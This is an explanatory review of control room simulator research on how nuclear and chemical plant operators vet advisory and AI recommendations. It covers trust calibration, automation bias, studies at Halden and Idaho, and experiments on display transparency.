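# What control room simulator research reveals about humans vetting AI recommendations

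## The control room, its crew and its simulator

Control room simulator research is a branch of human factors engineering, the study of how people work with technical systems. Researchers have power plant operators, or students in their place, run a computer model of the plant, then simulate a fault and record how they respond. In some experiments, participants also have an advisory system, which is software that warns, diagnoses or recommends but leaves the action to people. Participants must vet each recommendation by deciding whether to accept it, reject it or check further before it takes effect. People who review the output of modern AI systems face a similar decision, and control room research provides several decades of evidence on how people handle it.

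Much of that evidence comes from nuclear plants, largely because of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water. *The evolution of the Human Systems and Simulation Laboratory* (Hall, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) recounts that the operators had alarms and warning indications but did not understand that they were losing coolant, and about 40 percent of the fuel melted. American regulators then required a training simulator at every plant, and human factors researchers began to study how operators come to misread a plant's condition.

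### A fault, seen from the control room

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American plants and their operators, describes a typical crew in its manual for inspectors, the *General Electric Systems Advanced Technology Manual* (2013). A shift manager is responsible for the whole plant. Under the shift manager, a unit supervisor commands one reactor and directs two unit operators, who work the controls. One operator does little besides watch the reactor panels, while the other handles tests and side jobs that would distract the first. The crew also has a shift technical advisor, a post created after the Three Mile Island accident. In an emergency, the advisor assesses the plant independently of the people running it.

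The panels carry hundreds of alarm tiles. When a measurement crosses its limit, a horn sounds and a tile flashes. If the alarm is unexpected, the operator silences the horn, reports the alarm to the supervisor, takes any urgent action, and checks that no other alarm came in at the same moment. The operator then opens the written procedure for that tile, which includes checking redundant instruments to establish whether the alarm is valid. This is a simple form of vetting, in which a person compares a device's signal with separate evidence.

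An off-normal transient, a period when a fault or disturbance moves the plant away from normal operation, can disrupt this routine. After a reactor shutdown, so many alarms may arrive that the crew suspends the formal response. The operators still acknowledge the tiles, but they judge for themselves which ones matter and speak up only about those that point to failing safety equipment or worsening conditions. The NRC manual also warns about nuisance alarms, which sound repeatedly for no useful reason. Operators who hear the horn naturally tend to assume that the nuisance alarm is back, and so miss a new one.

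The crew coordinates its work at this point through written emergency procedures. Since Three Mile Island, these have started from symptoms, such as falling pressure, so a crew can begin protecting the reactor before it knows what has broken. The supervisor stops at suitable moments for a short briefing in which every crew member gives input. Some actions need no permission, and any operator who sees reactor safety in jeopardy should shut the reactor down by hand.

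The plant can also shut itself down. A reactor trip, or scram, is a sudden shutdown, usually by driving control rods into the core. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008) describes a design in which four separate channels, each with its own sensors, monitor the important measurements. The reactor trips if any two channels show the same measurement at its limit, so a single faulty channel can neither cause a needless trip nor block a necessary one. When technicians take one channel out for testing, any two of the remaining three can still trip the reactor. A loss of power to the protection system also trips it. Nobody vets an automatic trip before it happens. The crew instead judges what has failed, which procedure applies, and whether to step in before the plant reaches an automatic limit.

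### Trust, reliance and the two ways to get it wrong

Suppose this crew has an advisory system and a tube breaks in one of the plant's two steam generators, A and B. A steam generator is a heat exchanger whose thin tubes separate radioactive reactor water from the water that boils to drive the turbine. The crew must find out which generator is leaking and isolate it. The advisory system displays a message that a tube has ruptured in B. The operator can check this because a broken tube tends to raise the water level in its own generator and the radiation reading on that generator's steam line.

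*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definition much later work cites, describes *trust* as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals in a situation where they are uncertain and vulnerable. Here, that means the operator expects the message to help find the leak. *Reliance* is what the operator does, for instance closing the valves on B because the message named B. Trust and reliance often go together but can differ. An operator with little trust in the software may follow it because time is short, and one who trusts it highly may still check because the procedure demands it. According to Lee and See, trust influences reliance most when the automation is too complex, or events too unexpected, for anyone to understand it fully, as is generally the case in a transient. They add that reliance is usually a matter of degree. For example, the operator might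 use the message only to choose which generator to examine first.

*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust in a system and how reliable that system is in the situation at hand. Suppose the software named the right generator in 95 of 100 trials, all with healthy radiation monitors. Tonight the monitor on generator B has drifted upward, and the software depends heavily on it. The strong trust that fitted the trials is now badly calibrated, although neither the software nor the operator has changed.

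*Automation bias* means using a machine's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. An operator who reads the message and isolates generator B without checking the water levels shows this bias, and will isolate the wrong generator if the broken tube is in A. The bias can also lead operators to miss a problem that is not in the message, such as a valve that has also stuck open. But accepting wrong advice is not always automation bias, because an operator may check the readings carefully, find them ambiguous and choose wrongly.

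Lee and See use the word *misuse* for relying on automation where its critical assumptions do not hold, and *disuse* for rejecting capabilities it really has. Isolating B because of a drifting monitor is misuse, and the crew gives up a healthy generator while A keeps leaking. It is disuse if the message is right but the operator, remembering several false warnings from last month, spends ten minutes repeating the diagnosis while reactor water escapes. Reducing one can easily increase the other. For example, a crew that hears only about the software's mistakes will probably follow less of its bad advice but also less of its good advice.

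As long as the advice is right, an operator who never checks it gets the same result as a careful one, and gets it sooner. If the advice is always wrong, the operator who ignores it performs best. To measure vetting, researchers therefore have to give operators both right and wrong advice, and nobody can do that in a working reactor.

### Many students or a few real crews

Simulators vary widely in how much of the plant they include. *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator* (Blackett, 2023) lists the four types that the International Atomic Energy Agency recognizes. A full-scope simulator models the plant's systems in detail and in real time, in an actual control room setting. A part-task simulator models only some systems of a particular plant, and an "other-than-full-scope" simulator has a different interface from the plant it copies. A basic principles simulator demonstrates only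 the general physics. Researchers also build microworlds, which are simplified simulated processes that students or single operators can learn in hours.

In a full-scope simulator, a licensed crew, meaning operators whom a regulator has qualified to run a plant, can work in its usual roles with realistic alarms and procedures. But the samples are small. Licensed operators are expensive and their plants need them, as Ulrich (2022) points out in *Studying Control Room Operations on a Shoestring Budget*. The plants' own training simulators are also rarely available. Hall and colleagues cite a 1992 survey that found they were used for an average of 2,000 hours a year, or about 38 hours a week. The Norwegian study *Crew Situation Awareness, Diagnoses, and Performance* had only eight crews, who worked through five scenarios over two or three days.

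Suppose a full-scope simulator study has eight crews, and four of them get an advisory system. The study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent threshold only if the true averages of the two groups were more than two standard deviations apart, which is a very large effect. With 35 students in each group, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation would be enough. Running every crew both with and without the advice helps because each crew can be compared with itself, but crews also learn from their first run. A full-scope study that finds no difference between two designs is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

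Researchers can get larger samples by recruiting students, though how well students can stand in for operators is a separate question for the design of review tests. *Novices as Models of Expert Operators* reanalyzes work from the NRC's Human Performance Test Facility, comparing a study of 71 student novices with one of 18 expert operators. Rancor, a microworld Ulrich developed, is simple enough that participants in its first experiments needed only an hour of training before they brought a simulated reactor from shutdown to full operation. In a later study, 20 nuclear engineering students and 20 licensed operators from South Korea each handled ten scenarios with plant faults.

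Error rates from a simplified simulator, or microworld, are a poor guide to the rates in a plant. Participants in the Korean study made errors at a significantly higher rate than earlier studies had found on full-scope simulators, which Ulrich still calls the gold standard. A simple model also limits which faults researchers can stage. Blackett and colleagues assessed a basic principles simulator after a small trial with two former operators. It had 16 silent alarms and no electrical systems, and the team concluded that the alarm system would need extensive redesign before they could use the simulator to study disturbances in several reactors at once.

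Two laboratories account for much of the full-scope research. The Halden project in Norway began as an international research programme in 1958, started studying human factors in 1967 and opened its simulator laboratory, HAMMLAB, in 1983. The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs the laboratory, which now has three full-scope simulators and brings in professional crews, according to IFE's *HAMMLAB*.

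The US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory started its own simulator facility in 2010 to help American plants replace analog controls with digital ones. According to Hall and colleagues, the facility has had 54 touchscreens since a 2022 remodel, and they can imitate the panels of different plants.

The OECD Halden Reactor Project's *Installation of Halden Reactor Project Digital Interface Prototypes* (2013) compares the Halden control room with a conventional American one, the kind that Idaho's panels imitated. Halden operators sat at workstations with computer-based procedures and prioritized alarm lists, while operators in the American room stood at the boards with paper procedures and alarm tiles. A crew from a conventional American plant that visits Halden therefore has to cope with an unfamiliar room as well as the fault.

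### What the instruments pick up

If the message in the broken-tube example is wrong and the leak is in A, the simulator's log records to the second when the fault began, when each alarm sounded and when the operator touched each control. Researchers use the log to measure how long the operator took to detect the leak and to isolate it. They can also count errors, which *Operator Performance Metrics for Control Room Modernization* (Boring, Joe and colleagues, 2015) defines to include failures to act as well as wrong actions. These are the most objective data available, but they don't show why the operator acted, so a lucky guess and a sound diagnosis can leave identical logs. Speed is an especially awkward measure of vetting because checking takes time, and an operator who skips it will look efficient until the advice is wrong.

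Expert scoring fills part of the gap. At Halden, specialists watch the crew from a gallery or replay the session afterwards, and rate different aspects of its performance. They can credit an operator for noticing that the water level in B looks normal only if the operator says so aloud. The score also depends on what the experts think good work looks like.

Other measures assess the operator's understanding. Situation awareness, an idea from the psychologist Mica Endsley, means knowing the current state of the process, what it means and where it is heading. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) notes that there is no single standard way to measure it. One approach is to freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask questions such as which generator's level is rising. The great advantage is that the answers are right or wrong, but the pause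 interrupts the work and the questions may influence where the operator looks next.

An easier approach is to give operators a questionnaire after the scenario. In *Revisiting the Brief Nuclear Usability Measure*, Kovesdi (2024) examined such ratings from ten licensed operators at three American plants, using Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when questions meant to measure the same thing get consistent answers. Alpha was 0.79 for the workload questions but only 0.48 for the situation awareness questions. Ten people is a very small sample, but there is good reason to expect this result, because it is hard for people to report on conditions they are not aware of. Kovesdi suggests that the awareness ratings may reflect confidence instead. If so, an operator who isolated the wrong generator but felt certain it was the right one would score well.

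Workload ratings are more consistent, but a high score may not show whether the alarms, the procedure or the advisory system overloaded the crew. Braarud and Pignoni (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators*, observe that it is difficult to determine the nature of excessive workload with any of the existing techniques. Trust questionnaires record only attitudes, and an operator who reports moderate trust may still follow every message.

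The remaining option is to track operators' eyes. Control room information is mostly visual, so Andersen and Hauland, at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, proposed measuring situation awareness by which information operators look at. Operators can look at information without understanding it, and Boring and colleagues warn that eye tracking, like situation awareness itself, may turn out to be a surrogate for the performance measures that an evaluation needs. That objection seems right for judging a new control panel, but it has less force for automation bias, because the definition depends on whether the person looked at the evidence. A record of an operator isolating B without ever looking at the water level in A comes about as close to observing automation bias as any of these measures can.

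## Choosing what the system should tell the crew

An advisory system can give the crew an early warning, a diagnosis, the written procedure that fits, or a specific action to take. Idaho National Laboratory built a prototype that offers all four. *A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2014) describes how it responds to a leak in the chemical and volume control system, which cleans the reactor's cooling water and regulates its amount. The display first warns that the reactor is losing coolant and counts down the time until the loss would trip the reactor. It then gives a diagnosis, a 99.9 percent probability of a leak in the loop that removes dissolved impurities, and highlights that loop in green on a diagram of the pipes. It also names the procedure for this condition and suggests actions, but the operator decides whether to take them.

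Each further piece of advice saves the crew some work but gives them more to vet. To check the warning, an operator only has to confirm on another instrument that the plant is losing coolant. To check the diagnosis, the operator has to consider what else could produce the same readings. A recommended action can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right, for example if it needs a pump that is out for maintenance. But a warning alone leaves the crew with all of the diagnostic work.

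Aviation has moved a long way in this direction. Ulrich and colleagues recount that collision avoidance systems at first showed pilots the altitudes and flight paths of other aircraft, and now also recommend a change of course. Nuclear plants have been slower, and a support system that engineers proposed for a German plant in the 1980s was never used. Three licensed operators and an instructor liked the Idaho prototype, but they had only seen a presentation of it and had not tested it.

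### Early tests of computer diagnosis

The Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute developed DISKET, an expert system that diagnoses disturbances by applying rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. In the spring of 1991, the Halden project tested it with nuclear plant operators, who diagnosed disturbances on a full-scope simulator either with or without it. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* reports that DISKET improved the quality of the operators' diagnoses, but those who had it searched for a cause directly and narrowly, while those without it searched much more broadly and with less focus.

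The narrow search may partly explain why the diagnoses improved, since operators spent less effort on causes that did not fit. It becomes a weakness if the suggested cause is wrong, or if there is a second fault that nobody looks for, like the stuck valve in the broken-tube example.

Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee included combined faults of this kind in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system* (1994). They built a monitoring and diagnosis system for a simulated nuclear plant and compared people who had it with a control group in a model of a normally equipped control room. They argued beforehand that the system could help or hinder operators. It gives them extra information about causes and consequences, but it could leave them with too little to do if they merely follow its advice, or too much because it is one more thing to understand and check.

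The aided group did better on malfunctions with several causes at once and on malfunctions they had not practiced in training. The first result eases the worry about narrow searching, at least where the software can handle more than one fault. The second is probably more useful to a plant, because crews rehearse the common faults and can often recognize them without help. A diagnosis is also hardest to vet when the fault is unfamiliar, because the operator has little to compare the computer's answer with.

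Software can also skip the explanation and help the operator find the right procedure. Hsieh and colleagues tested an aid of this kind in 2012 with 32 graduate students trained to stand in for new nuclear operators. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Hsieh's test, errors and decision time both fell by 25 percent and accuracy rose by 18 percent. Choosing among abnormal procedures is a good task for a computer because the list is fixed and each procedure has stated entry conditions. The operator can also check the recommendation by comparing those conditions with the instruments before starting.

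### A leak that the alarms would miss for 26 minutes

Idaho later tested its support system with licensed crews. For *Operator-in-the-Loop Study for a Computerized Operator Support System (COSS)*, Ulrich, Lew and colleagues (2017) brought in three crews of three from one plant, two in August 2016 and one in August 2017. They set up the laboratory's full-scope simulator to resemble the crews' own control room.

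The simulated plant was at full power when the 2017 crew dealt with a small leak in the letdown line, which draws water out of the reactor's cooling system for cleaning. The support system relied on PRO-AID, a fault detection program from Argonne National Laboratory that compares sensor readings with a model of the plant. The model uses conservation equations, which express physical constraints such as the rule that water entering a pipe must come out somewhere. PRO-AID detected the fault within 18 seconds. The plant's ordinary alarms would not have gone off until 26 minutes after the leak began.

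The diagnosis was much less complete than the warning. With the sensors available, PRO-AID could only place the fault between an isolation valve and the reactor coolant filters, and it could not determine whether the pipe was leaking or blocked. The display highlighted all the suspect components in yellow-green and recommended the procedure for a loss of letdown, which isolates the line while the plant keeps running. That recommendation did not depend on a complete diagnosis. A system may therefore have good grounds for recommending a procedure before the diagnosis is certain, and it would be a mistake to withhold the procedure until then.

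The crew found the early diagnosis useful but said the highlighting could draw operators to the wrong information instead of the reduced flow in the letdown line. Ulrich and colleagues agreed but did not yet know how to make the software pick out the most relevant indicator for each fault.

The crew's suggestion matters for vetting. Eighteen seconds into the leak, no alarm tile has lit up, so the operator cannot confirm the warning in the usual way. A highlighted pipe only shows the software's conclusion. The flow reading is evidence for that conclusion, so the operator can use it to judge whether something is really wrong. An early warning gives the crew time for this check, but they also need to know which reading to look at.

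The display did this better when the same crew handled a second fault. A seal on a reactor coolant pump was leaking too slowly to trigger any alarm. PRO-AID traced the problem to the seal within a few seconds. The display highlighted the seal next to small graphs of recent readings, and the operators examined the pump's pressures and diagnosed the leak themselves within two minutes.

The gap between 18 seconds and 26 minutes compares a program with a set of alarms, and doesn't directly measure crew performance. Operators watch their instruments between alarms, and a good crew might notice the falling flow well before 26 minutes. Ulrich and colleagues report no time for a crew that faced the leak without the support system, so the actual time saved is unknown.

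Idaho also tried a more modest design on the turbine controls. It showed the number of active faults, marked the affected component with a letter and described the problem in a line of text or a small graph, but gave no procedures. The operators preferred the graph, and they wanted the panel to stay on the screen even when there were no faults to report. When the software classified a sensor as faulty, it could also replace the reading with its own estimate and display a message about the change. This feature deserves more caution than it received, because if the classification is wrong, the operator loses a piece of evidence and sees the software's estimate instead.

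The operators warned of cognitive tunneling, in which a person fixes on a small part of the information and misses the rest. If the software identifies the wrong component as the cause, it draws attention away from the real one. The designers replied that operators can quickly dismiss the message and that the marker appears among related components, where operators can judge whether it makes sense. Both features are more useful to an operator who already doubts the message than to one with no reason to doubt it.

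The two crews from 2016 had similar concerns about computer-based procedures. They liked having live plant readings inside each step, but did not want the software to act without their permission. When the operators at the boards had the procedure on their own screens, they thought they might concentrate on it too much and neglect everything else. The crews also wanted to see how PRO-AID reached its conclusions.

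All of this evidence comes from operators thinking aloud during the scenarios and from discussions afterward. Ulrich and colleagues relied on these comments instead of performance statistics because they had only nine operators. Such statistics would have been hard to interpret in the 2016 study anyway, because each crew met nearly the same fault on three versions of the control board and would have expected it by the second. The studies are useful for identifying problems that experienced operators can foresee, but they do not establish that crews perform better with the support system.

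### AI advice in a simulated chemical plant

In a larger experiment, reported in *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 volunteers and analyzed data from 87. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were staff. After an hour of training, each person worked alone through three faults in a simplified simulation of a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol.

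The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups and added one kind of support at a time. The first group had unsorted alarms and paper procedures, and the second had alarms sorted by importance. The third group also had its procedures on the screen. The fourth had the same support as the third, plus an AI system that detected the fault early, described its likely consequences and recommended a short series of steps. The third and fourth groups differed only in the AI, so comparing them isolates its effect.

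*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) explains how the AI arrived at its advice. In the easiest scenario, the methanol tank's automatic pressure controller fails and too little nitrogen flows in. In the AI's probability model of the plant, a low flow conflicts with an automatic controller that is switched on, so the model infers that the control valve has failed. It then works out which action has the best expected result, and recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic meters an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error on the simulator, narrows this to 5.6. The operator sees the exact figure only if it falls within the probability model's range.

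In the second scenario, the nitrogen supply itself fails. The operator has to switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and meanwhile slow a pump so the tank does not lose pressure too fast. In the third and hardest scenario, a cooling fault that only a field worker can repair could overheat the reactor, and the operator has to keep the temperature down until 18 minutes are up, amid a flood of alarms. The results below compare the group with AI advice to the group that had only on-screen procedures.

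| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fails, with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first action | Faster with AI | Faster with AI | No significant difference |
| Time to recover | Faster with AI | Faster with AI | Does not apply |
| Number of alarms set off | Fewer with AI | Fewer with AI | No significant difference |
| Closeness to the correct setting | No significant difference | Closer with AI | No significant difference |
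| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI made people faster at the two simpler faults but had almost no measurable effect during the alarm flood, when they most needed help. The only significant difference there was that the AI group acknowledged more alarms.

Amazu and colleagues ran 34 significance tests on this comparison and 96 across the three comparisons between neighboring groups, and they report no correction for running so many. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 96 tests would produce about five false positives if none of the support tools had any effect. Eight of the AI results remain significant under a strict correction, which divides the threshold by 96. All eight come from the two simpler scenarios, and most concern speed, so the gains in speed are very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in acknowledged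 alarms is not significant after the correction.

The lack of any significant effect on errors is harder to interpret. An error here meant an outcome such as a plant shutdown or a dangerously hot reactor. The AI had no room to help in the easiest scenario, where nearly everyone succeeded whatever support they had, but it had plenty in the alarm flood, where most people failed. Amazu and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the data. In one, the estimated chance of success in the flood was 36 percent with on-screen procedures alone and 31 percent with AI added. In the other, it was 43 and 45 percent. With 21 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the AI helped a little, hurt a little or did nothing. The only significant difference in error rates in the study came from sorting the alarms by importance, which reduced errors in the flood, and that difference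 would not be significant after the correction either.

It is also unclear which part of the advice made people faster. The AI often reported the fault before any alarm had sounded, so its users could start responding sooner. An early warning alone might have produced much of the same gain. Testing this would require another group that received the warning at the same moment but no diagnosis or recommended steps. None of the experiments described so far compared different forms of advice on the same fault in this way.

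Participants may have understood the plant less well when the AI helped them work faster. Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 participants without the AI and 25 with it on two measures of situation awareness. A questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference, but the AI group scored significantly lower when observers questioned participants during the scenarios. The researchers suggest that people relied too heavily on the AI and did not build their own picture of the plant.

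That explanation is plausible, but the groups were measured differently. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, list separately worded questions for the AI group, about what the suggestion was and whether it was clear. Observers also asked this group the first question as early as the second minute, compared with around the sixth for many other participants. People questioned that early have had less time to understand the fault, whether or not they have AI support.

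The claim that the AI reduced workload is weaker still. Overall scores on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the groups, though the AI group reported less frustration.

Observers noted that many participants in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures, and that some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to follow a procedure properly. Several did not notice the AI's suggestions right away. Others tried to follow the AI and the procedure together, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. The steps were similar, but the AI's version was shorter and changed with the state of the plant, so the two did not match line by line. A plant that adds recommended actions to its existing procedures should expect the same confusion unless the display shows how they correspond.

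It is hard to guess from this how licensed operators would respond. Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures, but also found that those more familiar with control rooms made more use of the AI's suggestions.

None of the formaldehyde plant researchers set out to test wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's suggestions as optimal and measured how closely people followed them, though some suggestions fell short. When the nitrogen supply failed, the AI first diagnosed a control valve fault and changed its diagnosis after ten seconds. In the cooling scenario, its first recommendation could not fix the fault. These were steps toward the intended solution, and nobody measured whether participants could spot the flaws. Ulrich and colleagues report no trial of wrong advice at Idaho, although the operators there worried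 about it, and the abstracts of the DISKET and Sassen experiments mention none. The benefits found in all these studies therefore don't show how people handle bad recommendations.

### AI assistants in American plants in 2026

American nuclear plants now use generative AI that answers questions in ordinary language, mainly to search documents. Pacific Gas and Electric's Diablo Canyon plant in California was the first to install such a system on site. The software company Atomic Canyon announced the installation in November 2024, and in August 2026 it launched NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, for the wider American fleet. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), one part of NIVA answers questions using regulations, industry standards and technical reports, and another finds records of relevant events at other plants.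 Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies that tried it during a six-month pilot.

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors received an offer to bring AI into their operations this year, and that most accepted. "Operations" here covers a broad range of work, including looking up standards and old incident reports. These documents can inform a decision about the plant, but there is normally time to read them before anyone acts.

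Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant and planned to start a pilot before the end of 2026. Its name suggests it would come closer to diagnosis, though people troubleshoot equipment in maintenance and engineering offices as well as in control rooms. Nuclearn and GSE Solutions are adding AI to plant simulators to help train operators and analyze their sessions, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*.

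Research on reactor control is moving toward automation more than advice. Patel (2026), in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, a first in the United States. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes a partnership between Microsoft and the Department of Energy that aims to automate reactor control with AI at national laboratories. None of these reports describes a language model that advises operators while they control a commercial reactor.

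## Showing the crew what the system is doing

The operators who tried Idaho's support system wanted a clearer view of the plant and an explanation of how the software reached its conclusions. These two aids expose mistakes in different ways.

In the broken tube example, the leak is in steam generator A, but a radiation monitor on B is drifting and the software's message wrongly places the leak in B. If the screen shows both water levels side by side, the operator can see the level rising in A and reject the message without knowing anything about the software. An explanation of the diagnosis would show that it depends mostly on one radiation monitor, so the operator would know what to check. But if the operator doesn't check the monitor, the explanation only makes the wrong message more persuasive. Showing the plant readings also has a weakness, because the operator has to work out what they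 mean, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

### A clearer view of the plant

Most control room screens are mimic diagrams, which show the pipes, pumps and valves with readings beside them. Ecological displays also show the physical relations between the readings, such as whether the heat entering a component matches the heat leaving it. Conventional displays show the information that operators need for the faults the designers expect. Conservation of mass and energy holds during every fault, so a display based on it should also reveal problems that nobody foresaw. Idaho's fault detection program relied on the same physical laws, but an ecological display leaves the comparison to the operator.

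Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested such displays on Halden's full-scope simulator of a boiling water reactor, with six licensed crews from a plant identical to the simulated one. Each crew had a reactor operator and a turbine operator, but the new displays covered only the turbine side, so the results concern only the six turbine operators.

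Every crew worked through six scenarios, two with each of three kinds of display: computerized copies of the plant's old wall panels, improved mimic diagrams with small trend graphs, and ecological displays. The plant's procedures covered the faults in half of the scenarios, but no procedure could resolve those in the rest. An expert gave the operators points for actions that specialists had listed beforehand as the best response, scoring the five to ten minutes before the first alarm separately from the 30 to 40 minutes after it.

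The ecological displays helped in events that nobody had planned for, but only before the first alarm. After that, the three displays produced nearly the same scores, as they did throughout the faults that had procedures. The effect of the display depended on both the kind of fault and the phase (F(2, 9) = 6.08, p = 0.02), and this interaction accounted for 12 percent of the variance in the scores.

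Lau and colleagues had expected the advantage to last throughout an unplanned event, so the result supports only part of their theory. There is also very little data, with only six scores for each combination of display, kind of fault and phase, one from each turbine operator. The researchers adjusted the scores for the workload operators reported, so the result shows how well people solved problems at a given workload, which is not quite the same as how well they performed.

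Even so, an early warning is hardest to vet in the minutes before the first alarm. The Idaho crew had a warning long before any alarm could confirm it. A display that makes an imbalance visible during that time could supply the missing evidence. Lau's operators had no advisory system, though, so nobody has shown that ecological displays help people judge a warning.

Overview displays are a simpler way to show the plant. In older control rooms, everyone could see every reading on the wall. Digital rooms moved operators to their own screens, where colleagues cannot easily see what they are doing. An overview display puts the main readings back on a large shared screen. *Measuring Nuclear Control Room Operators' Performance in the Context of Overview Displays* (Fernandes, Braseth and McDonald, 2024) reports two studies at Halden with 25 licensed operators, 12 in one and 13 in the other. The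 operators worked alone in front of fixed screens on a full-scope simulator and used the overview, the workstation screens or both to answer questions about the plant, such as whether someone had reset the safety injection signal.

The overview in the first study matched the style of the workstation screens, and the operators answered 90 percent of the questions correctly. The second study used an overview meant for another plant, with different colors, and accuracy was 86 percent. Neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly between the three arrangements in either study.

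Fernandes and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the mismatched overview made performance worse. They pointed out that accuracy was lowest when operators had both the overview and the workstation screens, and that answers took about six seconds longer than in the first study. But the difference in accuracy was not significant, and the slower answers have a more obvious cause. The second study included operators from boiling water reactors, who were working on a simulator of a pressurized water reactor and took twice as long as the other operators. The others took about ten seconds per question, close to the nine-second average in the first study, so the colors can explain little of the delay.

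Nobody had to handle a fault in these studies. They therefore offer no evidence on whether an overview helps in an unplanned event.

### Two opposite meanings of transparency

Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, point out that "transparency" has two opposite meanings. In human factors research, it means seeing into the automation, so that its goals, activities and inner workings are visible. In fields such as remote operation and network design, it means seeing through the automation to the task. The technology works so smoothly that people don't notice it and feel they are acting on the task directly. Here, *transparency* has the human factors meaning of showing people what an automated system is doing, why, and within what limits.

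Hiding automation can be a good choice. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently, and few drivers would be safer if they had to monitor it. But hiding automation can also be dangerous, as it was in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its new engines made it more likely to pitch up too steeply, so Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s. When a sensor indicated too steep a climb, MCAS pushed the nose down without informing the pilots, whose manual did not mention it. Faulty sensors triggered MCAS on two flights, in 2018 and 2019, and both aircraft crashed while the pilots struggled to counter a system they could not understand.

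Skraaning and colleagues suggest that MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree, as a reactor protection system does. They do not take the crashes as proof that automation should always be visible, but they warn that designers can be drawn to hidden automation for reasons unrelated to safety. Boeing recorded in meeting minutes that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training.

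An advisory system can give operators advice without showing them the processing behind it. If Idaho's turbine display had replaced suspect sensor readings without a message, an operator trying to verify the software's diagnosis might have been checking it against values the software itself had supplied.

### Three experiments with licensed crews

The best evidence on transparency in control rooms comes from three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. All three used licensed operating crews and a full-scope nuclear simulator. In two of them, the displays showed what small automatic devices throughout the plant were doing. Jamieson and Skraaning's slides for a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, explain these devices. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the current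 situation. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure, while limitations and protections keep measurements within operating and safety limits. Automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order.

Crews performed better when they could see what these devices were doing. For example, an operator who sees on a display that an interlock has blocked a pump from starting doesn't need to check whether the pump is broken. Skraaning and Jamieson could not replicate the benefit in the remaining experiment, where automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing.

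The two successful experiments are probably the ones Britt, Skjerve and colleagues described in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (2002), which also came from Halden. Licensed operators dealt with two types of automation malfunction. Some had graphics and verbal messages about what the automation was doing, while others had to infer it from the plant. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but it revealed problems with the display. The follow-up found a clear effect.

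If these are the same experiments, the evidence for component-level transparency is less consistent than the 2019 summary suggests, because only the second experiment showed a clear benefit. The evidence is still valuable, particularly because the automation was malfunctioning and operators had to notice. The 2019 paper reports only one trial of the procedure automation, so its displays did not get a comparable second test.

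Slides by Jamieson appear to describe that trial, which Halden ran in 2009. The slides are in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), a collection of talks from a Norwegian human factors forum. A software agent took the plant from a cold start toward 50 percent reactor power. One display used circles to show the agent's current and planned activities, and another showed progress through the startup procedure. If the agent met a problem, such as a fault in the seal steam system, it paused and held the plant steady until the operator solved the problem and pressed "Continue".

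Crews did about as well overall with the agent as without it, but they were worse at detecting problems. The displays increased their trust in the automation. Operators liked the overview and said it helped them predict what would happen, but they found the agent's strategy unclear when it paused, and they wanted more control over the agent. More trust combined with poorer detection is a bad sign for anyone who has to vet a system's actions. However, the trust may have been deserved, and the agent itself could have caused the poorer detection, rather than its displays.

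There are several possible reasons why transparency did not help this time:

- The displays may have overloaded the crew. Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment as a case in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. The agent had its own displays, so watching it meant looking away from the plant.
- The crews were unfamiliar with automation that took control of a whole plant, as Jamieson and Skraaning note. They already knew interlocks and controllers from their own work, and a display is easier to use when it reports on something familiar.
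- The experiment also varied staffing, overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. With so much else changing, a real benefit could easily have gone undetected.
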